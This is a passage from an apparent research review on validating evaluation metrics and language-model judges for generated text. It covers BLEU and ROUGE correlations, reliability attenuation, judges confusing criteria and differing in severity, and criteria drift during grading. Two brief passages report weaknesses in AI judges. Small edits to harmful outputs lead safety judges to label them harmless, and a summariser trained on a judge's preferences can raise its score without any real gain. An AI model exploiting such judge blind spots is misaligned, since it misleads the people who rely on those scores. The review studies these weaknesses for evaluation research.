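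Even in translation, one year's correlation did not reliably predict the next year's. For news translated from English into German, the WMT competition reported correlations of −0.43 in 2009, 0.83 in 2013 and 0.22 in 2014. Some of this variation may be chance, and the reports changed correlation coefficients in 2014. Only one of the 34 papers correlated systems' BLEU scores with how well people performed a task, and those correlations were all low or negative. Reiter concluded that developers can use BLEU for quick checks while working on a translation system, but that it should not be the main evidence that a system works.

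According to *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), developers first validated most metrics by correlating them with human judgements on one task, but later studies often found no correlation or inconsistent ones. The paper cites a 2008 study by Liu and Liu in which ROUGE, a metric designed for summaries, correlated poorly with human evaluations of meeting summaries.

### How often researchers name the criterion

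Readers can check the evidence for a metric only if researchers say what they take it to measure. The best figures on how often researchers say this come from Yang and colleagues, whose survey of 14,171 papers covers the main programmes of four conferences.

Three open language models (DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B) answered four yes-or-no questions about each paper: whether it dealt with NLG, and whether it used automatic metrics, LLM judges or human evaluation. The majority answer counted, and a fourth model then checked the extractions against the full text. Yang and colleagues dropped tasks such as code generation and classification, where one can check an output by running it or comparing it with a correct answer. They kept the 30 most common remaining tasks, which left 3,334 papers.

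To check the extraction, two people read each of 110 papers, and a third settled their disagreements. The final extraction matched the human answers 75% to 95% of the time, depending on the question, while the two readers matched each other 80% to 92% of the time. Nearly all the errors were false positives. The models found at least 96% of the papers for which people answered yes, but 16% to 28% of the models' yes answers were wrong. Many of these errors came from papers that the readers did not count as NLG, and the later filter removed many of them. The survey's shares may still be somewhat too high. Researchers do not always agree on whether a trained metric that outputs a score counts as an LLM judge.

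Two human annotators, rather than the models, checked 50 randomly chosen papers that used automatic metrics and recorded, for each of 183 mentions of a metric, whether the paper stated which criterion it measured. They agreed that 21% of the mentions came with a stated criterion. Overall, one annotator found a criterion for 28% and the other for 36%, so deciding whether a paper states one takes some judgement. They agreed that only three of the 50 papers (6%) stated a criterion for every metric. The true share is therefore small, plausibly between about 1% and 17%.

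The most popular metrics were among the least likely to have a stated criterion. Papers gave one for 12% of the mentions of BLEU, 11% for ROUGE and none for METEOR or BERTScore, which compares words by their meaning in context. When researchers stated a criterion for a general metric, they disagreed. One paper took BLEU to measure coherence, another retention of content and a third relevance. Papers took perplexity to measure fluency, coherence or style. The criteria were clearer for metrics designed for one purpose. For example, papers presented Distinct, which scores how varied a system's wording is, as a measure of diversity.

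### Which metrics and criteria occur together

For the full set of papers, Yang and colleagues could only count which terms occurred together. They used two measures. One is the share of papers with term A that also contain term B. The other is what they call a likelihood ratio:

LR(A → B) = P(B | A) / P(B | not A)

This ratio, which epidemiologists would call a relative risk, is 1 when papers with A are as likely as other papers to contain B. For example, 81.5% of translation papers report BLEU, and the ratio is 2.63, so about 31% of papers on other tasks report it.

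BLEU, which was invented for translation, has a share among translation papers 2.63 times its share among other papers. Because 31% of other papers use BLEU, this ratio could not exceed 1/0.31, or about 3.2, even if every translation paper used it. COMET, a metric trained to predict human judgements of translations, has a ratio of 19 because few other papers use it. The ratio shows how specific a metric is to a task, while the plain share shows how much researchers on that task rely on it. BLEU's share among translation papers fell from 88.6% in 2020 to 61.8% in 2025, while COMET's reached 39.0%.

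Ratios based on a few papers are unstable. Among question-answering papers, 136 of 462 report exact match (the share of answers identical to the reference), compared with 90 of the other 2,872 papers, a ratio of 9.4. Among papers with human evaluation, three of the 22 that use a metric named "coverage" also assess factual accuracy relative to a source, compared with 25 of the other 1,689. That ratio is similar, at 9.2, but chance alone would produce about 0.4 such papers, and three is too few to be convincing across tests of many pairs. Yang and colleagues therefore ran a significance test on each pair and corrected for the number of tests.

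In dialogue and summarisation, most of the pairs that passed the test combined a common metric (BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR or BERTScore) with a common criterion (fluency, coherence or relevance). For instance, dialogue papers that report BLEU are about twice as likely as other dialogue papers to have people rate fluency. A few specialised metrics were more closely linked to a single criterion. FactCC, which checks summaries for factual errors, occurred almost exclusively with factual truth. No pair in question answering passed the test.

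Yang and colleagues conclude that researchers choose metrics and criteria largely independently, each by habit. Co-occurrence alone is weak evidence for this. A team might report BLEU for content and ask people about fluency because it knows that BLEU does not measure fluency. The counts cannot distinguish that team from one that confused content with fluency. The 50 papers that people read by hand are stronger evidence, because most teams did not say which of the criteria they meant BLEU to measure.

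### LLM judges alongside human evaluation

LLM judges appeared in fewer than 1% of the papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025. Human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2025, and automatic metrics stayed at about 95%. These trends could mean that LLM judges are replacing human evaluators, but they do not establish it.

Papers with a judge include human evaluation more often than other papers, whereas that claim, taken simply, implies they should include it less often. By the survey's counts, 433 of the 679 papers with a judge (64%) include human evaluation, against 1,278 of the other 2,655 (48%). After Yang and colleagues adjusted for year, task and conference in a regression, papers with a judge were still 1.28 times as likely to include it (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 1.41). Task mattered more, with papers on translation or question answering about half as likely as others to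 include human evaluation.

This counts against simple substitution, in which a team drops its raters once it has a judge. It does not rule out substitution, because teams that put more effort into evaluation may use both methods and so hide the teams that switched. Human evaluation was also 14% less likely in 2025 than in 2020 after the same adjustments, though the interval only just excludes no change.

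Having both methods in a paper does not mean that anyone compared them:

| Papers that used an LLM judge | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Compared the judge with human evaluation | 254 | 37% |
| Had human evaluation but no explicit comparison | 179 | 26% |
| Had no human evaluation | 246 | 36% |

About three quarters of the 179 papers in the middle row assessed at least one criterion both ways, so the comparison was possible for them. Yang and colleagues also report that under 8% of papers validated a judge, but that is a share of all 3,334 papers, most of which used no judge. The 37% figure is fairer, though it may be slightly too low because it doesn't count teams that relied on someone else's validation of the same judge.

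Where researchers did compare judges' scores with human ratings, agreement depended on the criterion. Median correlations were moderately high for overall quality, but near or below 0.4 for fluency and coherence, where results varied widely. People collected these results by hand from 70 papers, because the extraction model had missed most of them after the software that converted the PDFs to text dropped the tables.

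Yang and colleagues interpret this as a weakness of LLM judges on specific criteria. They may be right, but the correlations alone don't prove it. Human ratings of fluency may be noisier than ratings of overall quality, and the judge and the raters may have understood "coherence" differently.

### What a low correlation can mean

Correlating a metric with human ratings assumes that both measure the same construct. If a team builds a metric to detect factual errors in summaries and then correlates it with ratings of fluency, a low correlation is not evidence against the metric, since it may only mean that fluent summaries are not always accurate.

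A low correlation can therefore have at least three causes: the metric is poor, the ratings are unreliable, or the two measure different constructs. Unreliability limits the observed correlation through an effect that statisticians call attenuation, for which Charles Spearman worked out a formula in 1904:

r(observed) = r(true) × √(ρ(metric) × ρ(ratings))

Here ρ is the reliability of each set of scores, and r(true) is the correlation one would see without random error. Suppose the news developers compare an LLM judge's scores, which have a reliability of 0.9, with coherence ratings that have a reliability of 0.5 because only one person rated each summary. Even if the scores and the ratings measure exactly the same quality, the observed correlation cannot exceed √(0.9 × 0.5), which is about 0.67.

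If the developers observe a correlation of 0.60, dividing by 0.67 gives an estimated true correlation of 0.89, so most of the shortfall is due to the ratings. They can test this by adding raters. With four raters per summary and independent errors, the reliability of the average rating rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the observed correlation should rise to about 0.76. If they had observed only 0.30, the corrected value would be 0.45, and adding raters would still leave the correlation low.

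The developers cannot use the correction to tell whether a metric is poor or measures a different construct, since both lower the true correlation. To distinguish the two, they need ratings of other criteria.

| Cause | Correlation after correction | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable ratings | High | The observed correlation rises with more raters |
| Different constructs | Low | The metric correlates well with ratings of another criterion |
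| Poor metric | Low | The metric correlates poorly with ratings of every relevant criterion |

The formula assumes that the errors in the two sets of scores are independent. When they are not, the maximum correlation it gives can be far too low, as an experiment by Zhu (2026) shows in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged 180 short answers to science questions against checklists of ten points. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdicts were known. A version of Cronbach's alpha for yes-or-no scores was 0.52 for both the judge's verdicts and the correct ones. With those values, the formula would cap the correlation between the two sets of total scores at 0.52, but the actual correlation was 0.92.

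The formula failed because alpha treats an answer's uneven performance across the ten points as error, and the judge's totals and the correct totals came from the same ten points. That "error" was identical in both, so it did not lower the correlation between them. The formula fails in the same way when a metric and human raters score the same news articles and researchers use alpha across articles as the reliability. The correction should include only errors that the two sets of scores do not share, such as disagreement between raters or variation between runs of a judge. By this standard, ROUGE has a reliability of 1 because it is a fixed formula, and its correlation with ratings that have a reliability of 0.5 can be at most 0.71.

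Reliability also depends on how much the texts in the test differ in quality. Zhu simulated a judge that always got 4.72% of verdicts wrong and varied only how much the answers differed. Reliability, measured by alpha, ranged from 0.01, when the answers were all about equally good, to 0.68. A reliability estimate from one test set therefore cannot be used to correct a correlation from another. The low correlations on fluency may have a similar explanation, at least in part. Current systems rarely write clumsy sentences, so their true differences in fluency may be small compared with the noise in the ratings.

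A high correlation between a metric and human ratings can also be misleading. If the metric and the raters share an irrelevant preference, such as one for long answers, their shared errors inflate the agreement. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested predictors that used only the surface form of texts. These predictors reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public sets, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a well-known test of chatbots. A metric could therefore match many human verdicts without measuring what the raters meant to judge.

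### Xiao and colleagues' framework

Xiao and colleagues made an early attempt to separate these causes systematically. Their framework, MetricEval, includes the two reliability tests they ran on SummEval: test-retest reliability (which they call metric stability) and Cronbach's alpha (metric consistency). It also tests construct validity and concurrent validity. A metric has concurrent validity if it agrees with an already validated measure, such as expert ratings.

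Many researchers test only concurrent validity. The stability and consistency tests measure noise. Researchers can also apply the construct validity tests to human ratings before using those ratings as the standard.

The main tool for assessing construct validity is the multitrait-multimethod table, which psychologists introduced in 1959. It lists the correlation between every pair of scores when several raters each judge several qualities. One such table showed how closely the SummEval experts' ratings of coherence and relevance correlated.

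Xiao and colleagues then used factor analysis, which estimates the unobserved qualities behind a set of ratings and how closely they are related. The estimated correlation between coherence and relevance was .86, while the other pairs ranged from .51 to .68. A metric that measured relevance perfectly and ignored coherence would therefore still correlate at .86 with the underlying coherence factor, and developers who validated it on these ratings could easily present it as a coherence metric.

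They then compared the automatic metrics with the experts, using the factor estimates instead of the experts' average ratings to reduce the influence of noisy raters. The .65 correlation between G-Eval's coherence prompt and coherence comes from this comparison, and it was lower than the prompt's correlations with fluency and relevance. These figures are values of Kendall's τ, which tend to be lower than ordinary correlations. If the scores are normally distributed, a τ of .65 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about .85, so it is not directly comparable with the cap of 0.67 above.

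The most likely explanation for this pattern is that G-Eval's prompts measured something close to general quality. Its scores for coherence and relevance correlated with each other at .90, compared with .69 for the experts' factors, and its scores correlated with every quality the experts rated. Noise does not explain the pattern well, because random error in the coherence scores would have lowered all three correlations, not just the one with coherence. The consistency coefficients for G-Eval on GPT-4 and for the expert factors were also all .96 or higher.

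SummaQA, by contrast, responded only to consistency with the article. It uses a model to answer fill-in-the-blank questions from the summary. It correlated slightly less with the experts' consistency ratings than G-Eval's consistency prompt did, but Xiao and colleagues considered it the more desirable measure of consistency. A developer who chose the metric with the highest correlation would have picked G-Eval, and might then have mistaken improved fluency for improved consistency.

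The study covered only 17 systems and one kind of news article, so the rankings of metrics may not carry over to other data. The framework's factor analysis can suggest that ratings reflect four qualities or one, but someone has to work out what those qualities are. When ratings on two criteria appear to reflect a single quality, Xiao and colleagues recommend checking first whether the criteria's definitions differ, then the instructions to raters, and then whether the test set contains texts that are good on one criterion and poor on the other.

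The .90 correlation between G-Eval's coherence and relevance scores may also partly reflect a real overlap between the two qualities. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined halo, the tendency of an overall impression to affect ratings of separate qualities, in the scoring of student essays. Raw scores for different qualities might correlate at .48 for one LLM judge and .79 for another, but they correlated at .54 to .74 for trained human raters, mainly because good essays tend to be good in several ways. After a statistical adjustment for the essays' real quality, no LLM judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters on either of two sets of essays. For SummEval, the experts' correlation of .69 is a rough allowance for real overlap. G-Eval's .90 exceeds it, but with 17 systems the difference is equivalent to about 14 of the 136 pairs of systems changing order.

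### Later methods

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) explicitly tests a judge's reliability before comparing it with people. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate the underlying quality of each text and how that quality maps to a rating under each version of the prompt. The first phase needs no human ratings. It checks whether texts that receive the same rating have similar estimated quality across prompt versions, and whether at least 70% of the variation in the estimates reflects real differences in quality. Only judges that pass go on to the second phase, which examines how their assessments of quality differ from people's. This order keeps researchers from mistaking inconsistent ratings for a different standard of coherence.

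The 70% threshold has the weakness that Zhu found in alpha. Suppose the variance of a judge's estimation error is 0.25. On texts whose true quality has a variance of 1, reliability is 1/1.25, or 80%, and the judge passes. On a narrower set with a variance of 0.25, reliability is 0.25/0.5, or 50%, and the same judge fails. A low value may therefore only mean that the texts were too alike, although *Diagnosing the Reliability* interprets it as a sign that the model lacks the basic ability to judge. Zhu recommends reporting the spread of the texts next to any such coefficient and, where correct scores are known, computing the coefficient on those too.

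*Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them* (2026) addresses how to interpret the size of a correlation. It evaluates metrics for paraphrases written in a particular person's style, in several languages. It reports the usual correlations with the average of three annotators' ratings, and also scores each metric on a scale set by a trivial baseline and by the performance of human annotators. A correlation of 0.45 is impressive if counting words achieves 0.10 and a human annotator achieves 0.50, but not if counting words achieves 0.40. The paper also measures how much of the human ratings one metric accounts for that another misses. This would show the news developers whether a second metric adds information about coherence beyond what ROUGE provides.

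## Language models as judges of loosely defined criteria

Developers can use an LLM judge to score text for a criterion such as coherence by writing the criterion into the prompt. ROUGE doesn't allow this because its formula only counts matching words. Whether the judge's score measures the criterion depends on how well the prompt defines it and how closely the model follows the definition.

### The parts of a judging prompt

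*Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses a fairly typical prompt. It describes the task, names and defines one criterion, and presents the source and the text to judge. The model writes a short analysis followed by a rating from 1 to 5. Because the ratings vary from run to run, Hu and colleagues averaged ten of them.

The news developers could build a similar prompt for coherence:

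| Part | What the developers provide | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Coherence | The model relies on the definition alone |
| Definition | A new reader can tell how each sentence relates to the one before | The model applies whatever it associates with "coherence" |
| Scale | A description of each score from 1 to 5 | The model decides how bad a flaw must be to cost a point |
| Text | The summary without the article | The model can use the article to fill gaps in the summary |
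| Score | The average of ten ratings | One rating, which may change on the next run |

The developers specify the construct in the definition, but the other parts can alter it. One of Hu and colleagues' scales for coherence describes the lowest score as "full of self-contradictory or unrelated content". If the news developers copied that scale, they would add contradiction to a definition that left it out.

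Pita (2026), in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?*, uses the term "definitional opacity" for prompts that give only a criterion's name. The model has to supply the meaning, and the researcher can't tell which one it used. Human raters given only a name also have to supply a meaning, but they tend to choose different ones and therefore disagree. When Hu and colleagues gave people only a criterion's name, the most common answer accounted for 72% of responses on average, compared with 90% with a detailed definition. A single model may supply much the same meaning every time, so its ratings can look reliable even though nobody has defined the criterion.

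### Changing the definition and the text

Hu and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5 followed the definitions it received. They read about 300 papers, chose 11 common criteria and defined each in five styles. For grammaticality, these were:

- *Name only:* whether the text is grammatical.
- *Simplified:* whether it has no grammatical errors.
- *Default:* whether it is free of lexical and syntax errors, regardless of its content and meaning.
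- *Detailed:* the default, plus things to look for, such as tense errors and misspellings.
- *List:* the default, plus a description of each score from 5 to 1.

They then took 1,000 good texts, including news summaries and paraphrases, and changed each one in 18 ways. Each change was meant to damage one quality without affecting unrelated ones. GPT-4 made most of the changes, and 40 people judged a small sample to confirm which criteria each change should affect. The table shows how much the changes lowered GPT-3.5's scores, on average, when it had the detailed definitions.

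| Change and its target | Grammaticality | Coherence | Simplicity | Non-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes (grammaticality) | 3.65 | 1.16 | 1.30 | 1.22 |
| Sentences out of order (coherence) | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Uncommon phrases (simplicity) | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| Facts that conflict with the source (non-contradiction) | 2.78 | 2.91 | 2.54 | 3.68 |

A conflicting fact reduced the grammaticality score from about 5 for the original texts to just over 2, even though the sentences were still grammatical and the definition included an instruction to disregard content. Putting the sentences in the wrong order hardly affected the coherence score.

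The small drops are weaker evidence against the judge than the large ones. People compared the original and changed texts side by side, while the model scored each text separately. A flaw could be obvious in a comparison but too minor to lower a score out of five by a point. This doesn't explain why grammaticality fell by 2.78, which probably happened partly because the prompt included the source for every criterion. A judge without the source can't penalise a conflict with it, so developers can avoid this error by leaving the source out when the criterion doesn't require it.

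The style of definition made little difference to GPT-3.5's judgements, except for criteria with unfamiliar names such as "non-hallucination". It made more difference to people, whose judgements matched the researchers' expectations 94.4% of the time with detailed definitions and 76.8% with only the criterion's name. GPT-3.5 remained oversensitive to grammar and contradictions even when Hu and colleagues removed the criterion from the prompt.

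Similar scores across the five styles do not prove that the model ignored the definitions, because all five describe roughly the same quality. Hu and colleagues also suspect that the definitions' wording was close to what the model already associated with each criterion's name. Definitions with a different meaning are a better test. When Hu and colleagues used published definitions that mixed criteria, such as fluency with grammaticality, people's judgements changed more than the model's.

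GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at lowering scores when it should, but it more often changed scores that should have stayed the same. Telling the models to consider only the stated criterion improved results slightly and inconsistently.

### Newer judges

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model judge reverses its verdict when the criterion is reversed. They used HealthBench, a benchmark in which doctors wrote pass-or-fail criteria for answers to medical questions. An answer that passes a criterion should fail the opposite one. But when the researchers reversed the criterion and left the conversation and answer unchanged, the judge reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. When they instead kept the criterion and replaced an answer that met it with one that did not, the verdict changed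 as expected in 37.7% of 493 pairs.

Another language model wrote the reversed criteria and the paired answers, so faulty test items may account for some of the failures, although the researchers checked the items. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was already old by 2026. The results show that a judge can largely disregard a written criterion, but they are little evidence of how often the best judges do so.

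*LLM Judges as Raters* covers stronger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Twelve judges scored 977 Portuguese essays from 0 to 1,000 using the same written rubric. Their scores correlated about equally well with human scores (.47 to .56), yet the harshest judge's average was 219 points below the most lenient judge's. The rubric did not specify how severely to score, which left room for this difference. Upgrading from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points with no change to the prompt.

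A judge's severity matters less when the news developers use the same judge to compare two summarisers, since a harsh judge is usually harsh to both, but it matters a great deal when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600 points, 56% of all the essays passed on human scores but failed on one severe judge's scores. Adjusting the judge's scores to match human scores on 100 essays reduced this to 10%, though the judge then passed 16% that should have failed.

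Scoring each criterion in a separate request reduces confusion between criteria but does not eliminate it. When six of the cheaper judges scored each competency separately, the part of the correlation between competencies that the essays' real quality did not explain fell from a median of .31 to .16. Hu and colleagues found confusion even though they asked about one criterion at a time.

### A two-part test of validity

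Many studies of LLM judges check whether irrelevant changes, such as extra length, affect the verdict. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* argues that a valid judge must also change its verdict when the relevant quality changes. It measures the two requirements as probabilities:

S = P(same verdict after an edit that preserves the construct)

R = P(different verdict after an edit that changes the construct)

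S is invariance and R is sensitivity. Both are necessary, because a judge that gives every text the same verdict has perfect invariance and no sensitivity, while one that changes its verdict after any edit has perfect sensitivity and no invariance. Averaging the two scores would give each of these useless judges 0.5. The definitions also assume that each text has one correct verdict, which is not true of every criterion.

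The construct in the experiment was whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Suppose a study supports the claim "The drug may reduce pain in older adults." An edit to the claim's *scope* makes it cover more cases: "The drug may reduce pain in adults." An edit to its *strength* makes it more definite: "The drug reduces pain in older adults." Moving "in older adults" to the start of the sentence changes neither scope nor strength.

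One language model wrote the edits and another checked them, but people decided whether each edit made the claim go too far. Three annotators labelled all 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence was the original, and any two annotators agreed 85% of the time on average. A majority of annotators confirmed the intended direction for 246 of the 288 pairs meant to change the construct. Using human labels prevents a blind spot that the models share from determining which answers count as correct.

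Seven judges then graded the sentences. The researchers converted the grades to verdicts, choosing a cut-off for each judge that kept its invariance at 0.90 or higher. Without this limit, a judge could appear sensitive merely by changing its verdict often. On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. The most sensitive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict after 56.1% of the edits that mattered, and the least sensitive, Llama 4 Scout, after 9.3%.

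The judges responded to 38.3% of scope edits and 26.2% of strength edits. The gap had the same direction for all seven, although for Llama 4 Scout it was only 0.3 percentage points. The results for individual edits are more informative, because the two groups overlap:

| Edit | Group | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | Scope | 44.5% |
| Wider population | Scope | 29.9% |
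| Condition removed | Strength | 37.9% |
| Hedge removed, such as "may" | Strength | 21.0% |

If the same pattern holds for news, a language model judging accuracy would be about twice as likely to react when "some residents" becomes "all residents" as when "may have caused the fire" becomes "caused the fire". The second error could be just as serious for the person blamed.

The invariance figure is probably too high, because the study left out edits that added padding or detail, and length is known to sway judges. The researchers excluded these edits because the annotators could not agree on whether they changed a claim. The sensitivity figure may be too low, since a judge might register a change too small to cross its cut-off. All seven judges were small or inexpensive models, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better. The study covers four domains but does not report results for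 each one. According to the abstract, asking a model to be accurate affects scope and strength in opposite ways, but the body of the paper lists this as not measured.

The two-part test is also less new than the paper suggests. Hu and colleagues tested both requirements in 2024, and *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) includes both edits that should reverse a verdict and edits that should not. The paper's main advances are that people set the direction of every edit it used and that it compares judges' sensitivity at similar levels of invariance.

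### Why agreement with people is not enough

Pita argues that a judge whose scores agree with human ratings is a reliable coder but may not measure the construct, because it may rely on a surface feature that tends to accompany the construct. For example, a judge of coherence could give high scores to summaries with many words like "however" and "therefore". If good writers use these words more often, the judge's scores will match people's on ordinary summaries, but they will stop matching when a system learns to insert "therefore" between unrelated sentences.

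Such shortcuts can be hard to detect on popular benchmarks, because surface features alone predict many of the labels. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* found that choosing the shorter answer was correct for 59.7% of pairs on RewardBench, whose designers had tried to remove the advantage of longer answers.

People can make the same mistake as the judge. Pita cites a study by Matz and colleagues in which ChatGPT and human raters read transcripts of speed dates and scored how attracted the daters were to each other. ChatGPT's scores correlated with the human scores at .21 to .35, but both correlated at about .12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details. Both treated negative language as a sign of rejection, although it weakly predicted attraction in these conversations. A researcher who checked ChatGPT only against the human scores would have overestimated how well it detected attraction.

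Pita somewhat understates what agreement can show. Agreement with sound human ratings is still convergent evidence of validity, and it is more convincing when the test includes texts on which the likely shortcuts give the wrong answer.

Pita's remedy is to divide a construct into smaller yes-or-no questions, have the model quote the words that support each answer, and combine the answers by a stated rule. For coherence, the news developers might ask whether a new reader would know whom each pronoun refers to and whether each sentence follows from the one before. If the first question determined nearly every score, they would know they were mostly measuring whether pronouns are clear.

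This would make the judge easier to inspect, but Pita presents no new data to show that it makes scores more valid. The model could use a shortcut on each smaller question, or answer first and then find a quotation to support its answer.

### The arguments over using judges

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, argue that researchers adopted LLM judges before testing them properly. They question four assumptions: that the judges can stand in for people, evaluate capably, allow evaluation at scale and cost little.

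Critics of using language models as judges object that researchers validate them against human ratings that may themselves be poorly defined. They also question the models' capability as judges, because a judge's explanation can sound plausible without reflecting how the model reached its score. They cite work in which small changes to harmful outputs led safety judges to classify up to 100% of them as harmless.

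When discussing scale, Chehbouni and colleagues worry about using judges in both training and evaluation. Judges tend to favour text from models in their own family. If the news developers train a summariser on one judge's preferences and then evaluate it with the same judge, the summariser's score may rise because it has learned those preferences, even if readers see no improvement.

Chehbouni and colleagues accept that judges are generally cheaper than people, but say that researchers overlook other consequences, including energy use and crowdworkers' lost income. These are good reasons to hesitate before replacing people, though they do not show that a particular score is wrong.

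Supporters of language model judges emphasise their practical advantages. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes such judges as scalable and flexible, since a model can assess many kinds of text. A team can change the criterion by rewriting a paragraph, whereas a trained metric might need new training data. Judges are also cheap enough to evaluate every version of a system on thousands of texts, which few teams could afford to do with people.

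Judges are also consistent. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, nine of the twelve judges needed only one rating per essay to reach the study's standard for repeatable scores, and the other three needed two. But collecting more ratings from the harshest judge would only make its score more precise, not correct for its harshness.

The two sides disagree less than the title of Chehbouni and colleagues' paper suggests. Chehbouni and colleagues want researchers to evaluate each use of a judge in its own context, and they don't propose abandoning judges. Their review supports testing a judge before relying on it. It can't establish that current judges are generally invalid, because it was not exhaustive and much of its evidence comes from older models.

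### Whether published prompts make criteria explicit

A prompt is a written operationalisation that researchers can publish in full. This should be an improvement on human evaluation, where papers have usually left out the question put to raters. Publishing a prompt does not guarantee that it contains a definition, however. Chehbouni and colleagues compared the original SummEval instructions for fluency with those in three studies of LLM judges:

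| Evaluation | Definition of fluency | Form of the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Original human raters | Sentences are well written and grammatical | 1 to 5, with five summaries shown together |
| First judge study | Grammar, spelling, punctuation, word choice and sentence structure | 1 to 3, one summary at a time |
| Second judge study | The original definition | 1 to 5 or 1 to 100, one at a time |
| Third judge study | None | A choice between two summaries, or 1 to 10 |

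The old confusion over fluency has carried over into prompts, but readers can now compare the wording. The third study left the meaning of fluency to the model, and the first used a different definition from the one the human raters used. Three examples are too few to show how common either practice is.

The operationalisation includes the model as well as the prompt, however well the prompt defines the criterion, as the 219-point spread under one rubric shows. Researchers therefore also need to report the exact model version and how they turned its responses into scores. Even then, others may be unable to repeat the evaluation if the model becomes unavailable. During the essay study, the provider withdrew access to Claude Sonnet 4 before the researchers could use it on the English essays.

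Published prompts make the procedure more explicit than most reports of human evaluation did, and they also make the construct more explicit when they include a definition. But they don't show that the model applied the definition. Developers can investigate this more easily with a model than with people, because they can run the model afresh with a different prompt, whereas a human rater can't forget a definition they have read.

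The news developers could take 50 good summaries and make two altered copies of each, one with the sentences out of order and one with a wrong number. Under their definition, coherence scores should fall for the first copy and stay the same for the second. They could then repeat the test with a definition that covers only whether the summary keeps to one topic, so that sentence order should have little effect. If scores for the reordered copies still fall as far as before, the model is probably applying some standard of coherence other than the definition in the published prompt.

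## Whether quality can be defined before the outputs are read

Testing whether a judge follows the coherence definition is useful only if the definition is good. Some researchers doubt that anyone can write a good definition before reading the outputs, and others doubt that all raters should have to use the same one. If they are right, fixing a definition in advance could make an evaluation worse.

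### Criteria that change during grading

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched people work out their criteria while grading. The researchers had built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's output. GPT-4 suggests criteria, which the developer can edit, and then writes several candidate checks for each, either as Python code or as a prompt for an LLM judge. Meanwhile, the developer marks outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that best match those marks.

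Nine practitioners with experience of building on language models used the tool for up to 40 minutes each, thinking aloud. They were asked to check a system that extracted up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets. The system was instructed not to extract hashtags.

Participants had to grade outputs to work out the criteria they needed for grading. Their criteria changed as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call *criteria drift*. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first failed any output in which even one entity was not a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both decided that it was enough for most of the entities to be proper nouns.

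Two participants interpreted the rule about hashtags differently. For a tweet containing "#Nike", the first did not want Nike extracted at all, while the second wanted it extracted without the hash sign. EvalGen gave both a check for the hash sign, which suited only the second. The first refined the rule only after grading several outputs. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," said a third participant, who was also unsure about hashtags.

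Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely determine the criteria before people judge outputs. Nine people in one short session can't establish that, and the set-up probably increased drift. Most participants were checking someone else's system on a task they had only just met, so they had little reason to arrive with firm criteria. On the other hand, they were experienced and extracting names is a simple task, so one would expect more drift with something like coherence.

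Some of these changes are plainly improvements, such as adding a criterion for a fault that nobody foresaw. Loosening "all" to "most" is harder to judge. Perhaps users never needed every entity to be a proper noun, or perhaps the developers simply got used to the system's mistakes. The difference matters when they compare systems. Suppose two systems each extract three entities from each of 100 tweets:

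| Proper nouns among the three entities | System E | System F |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 60 tweets | 70 tweets |
| Two | 30 tweets | 5 tweets |
| One or none | 10 tweets | 25 tweets |

System F wins 70 to 60 if all the entities must be proper nouns, but System E wins 90 to 75 if only most of them must be. Developers who had read only System E's outputs before loosening the rule would have unintentionally biased the comparison in System E's favour.

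The usual reply is to expect the criteria to drift and to confine the changes to a pilot. In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni and colleagues recommend trying out the evaluation on a small set that mixes random and difficult cases, revising the criteria if necessary, and recording what changed and why the revisions stopped. The news developers could read summaries from every version, with the version names hidden, and revise their definition of coherence. They would then regrade the pilot summaries under the final wording and use the same wording for a fresh test set. If the test set exposed another gap in the definition, they could report the scores under the agreed definition and add the revised scores separately.

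One participant in Shankar and colleagues' study thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. That would catch common problems but not rare ones. If developers read 20 randomly chosen summaries and none gives them a reason to revise their definition, as many as 14% of all the summaries could still give them one, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 100 such summaries, the limit falls to 3%.

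Shankar and colleagues suspect that criteria would keep changing even with more time, because they depend on the outputs, and a new model or prompt produces new outputs. They compare this to a court of law, where new cases keep arriving. The comparison also supports writing definitions down, since courts publish the standards they apply and later courts can revise them openly. If a team keeps the old versions of a definition, it can still interpret the scores given under them.

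Holding to a rule too early can also distort grades. One participant twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades. In a pilot, people can change the earlier grades instead.

### Leaving a criterion undefined on purpose

A definition can also suppress disagreement that researchers ought to record. If they tell raters that "harmful" means violent or illegal, a rater who sees contempt for their religion in an output cannot mark it as harmful. The raters will agree more closely, but only because the researchers settled a question on which the raters might have disagreed.

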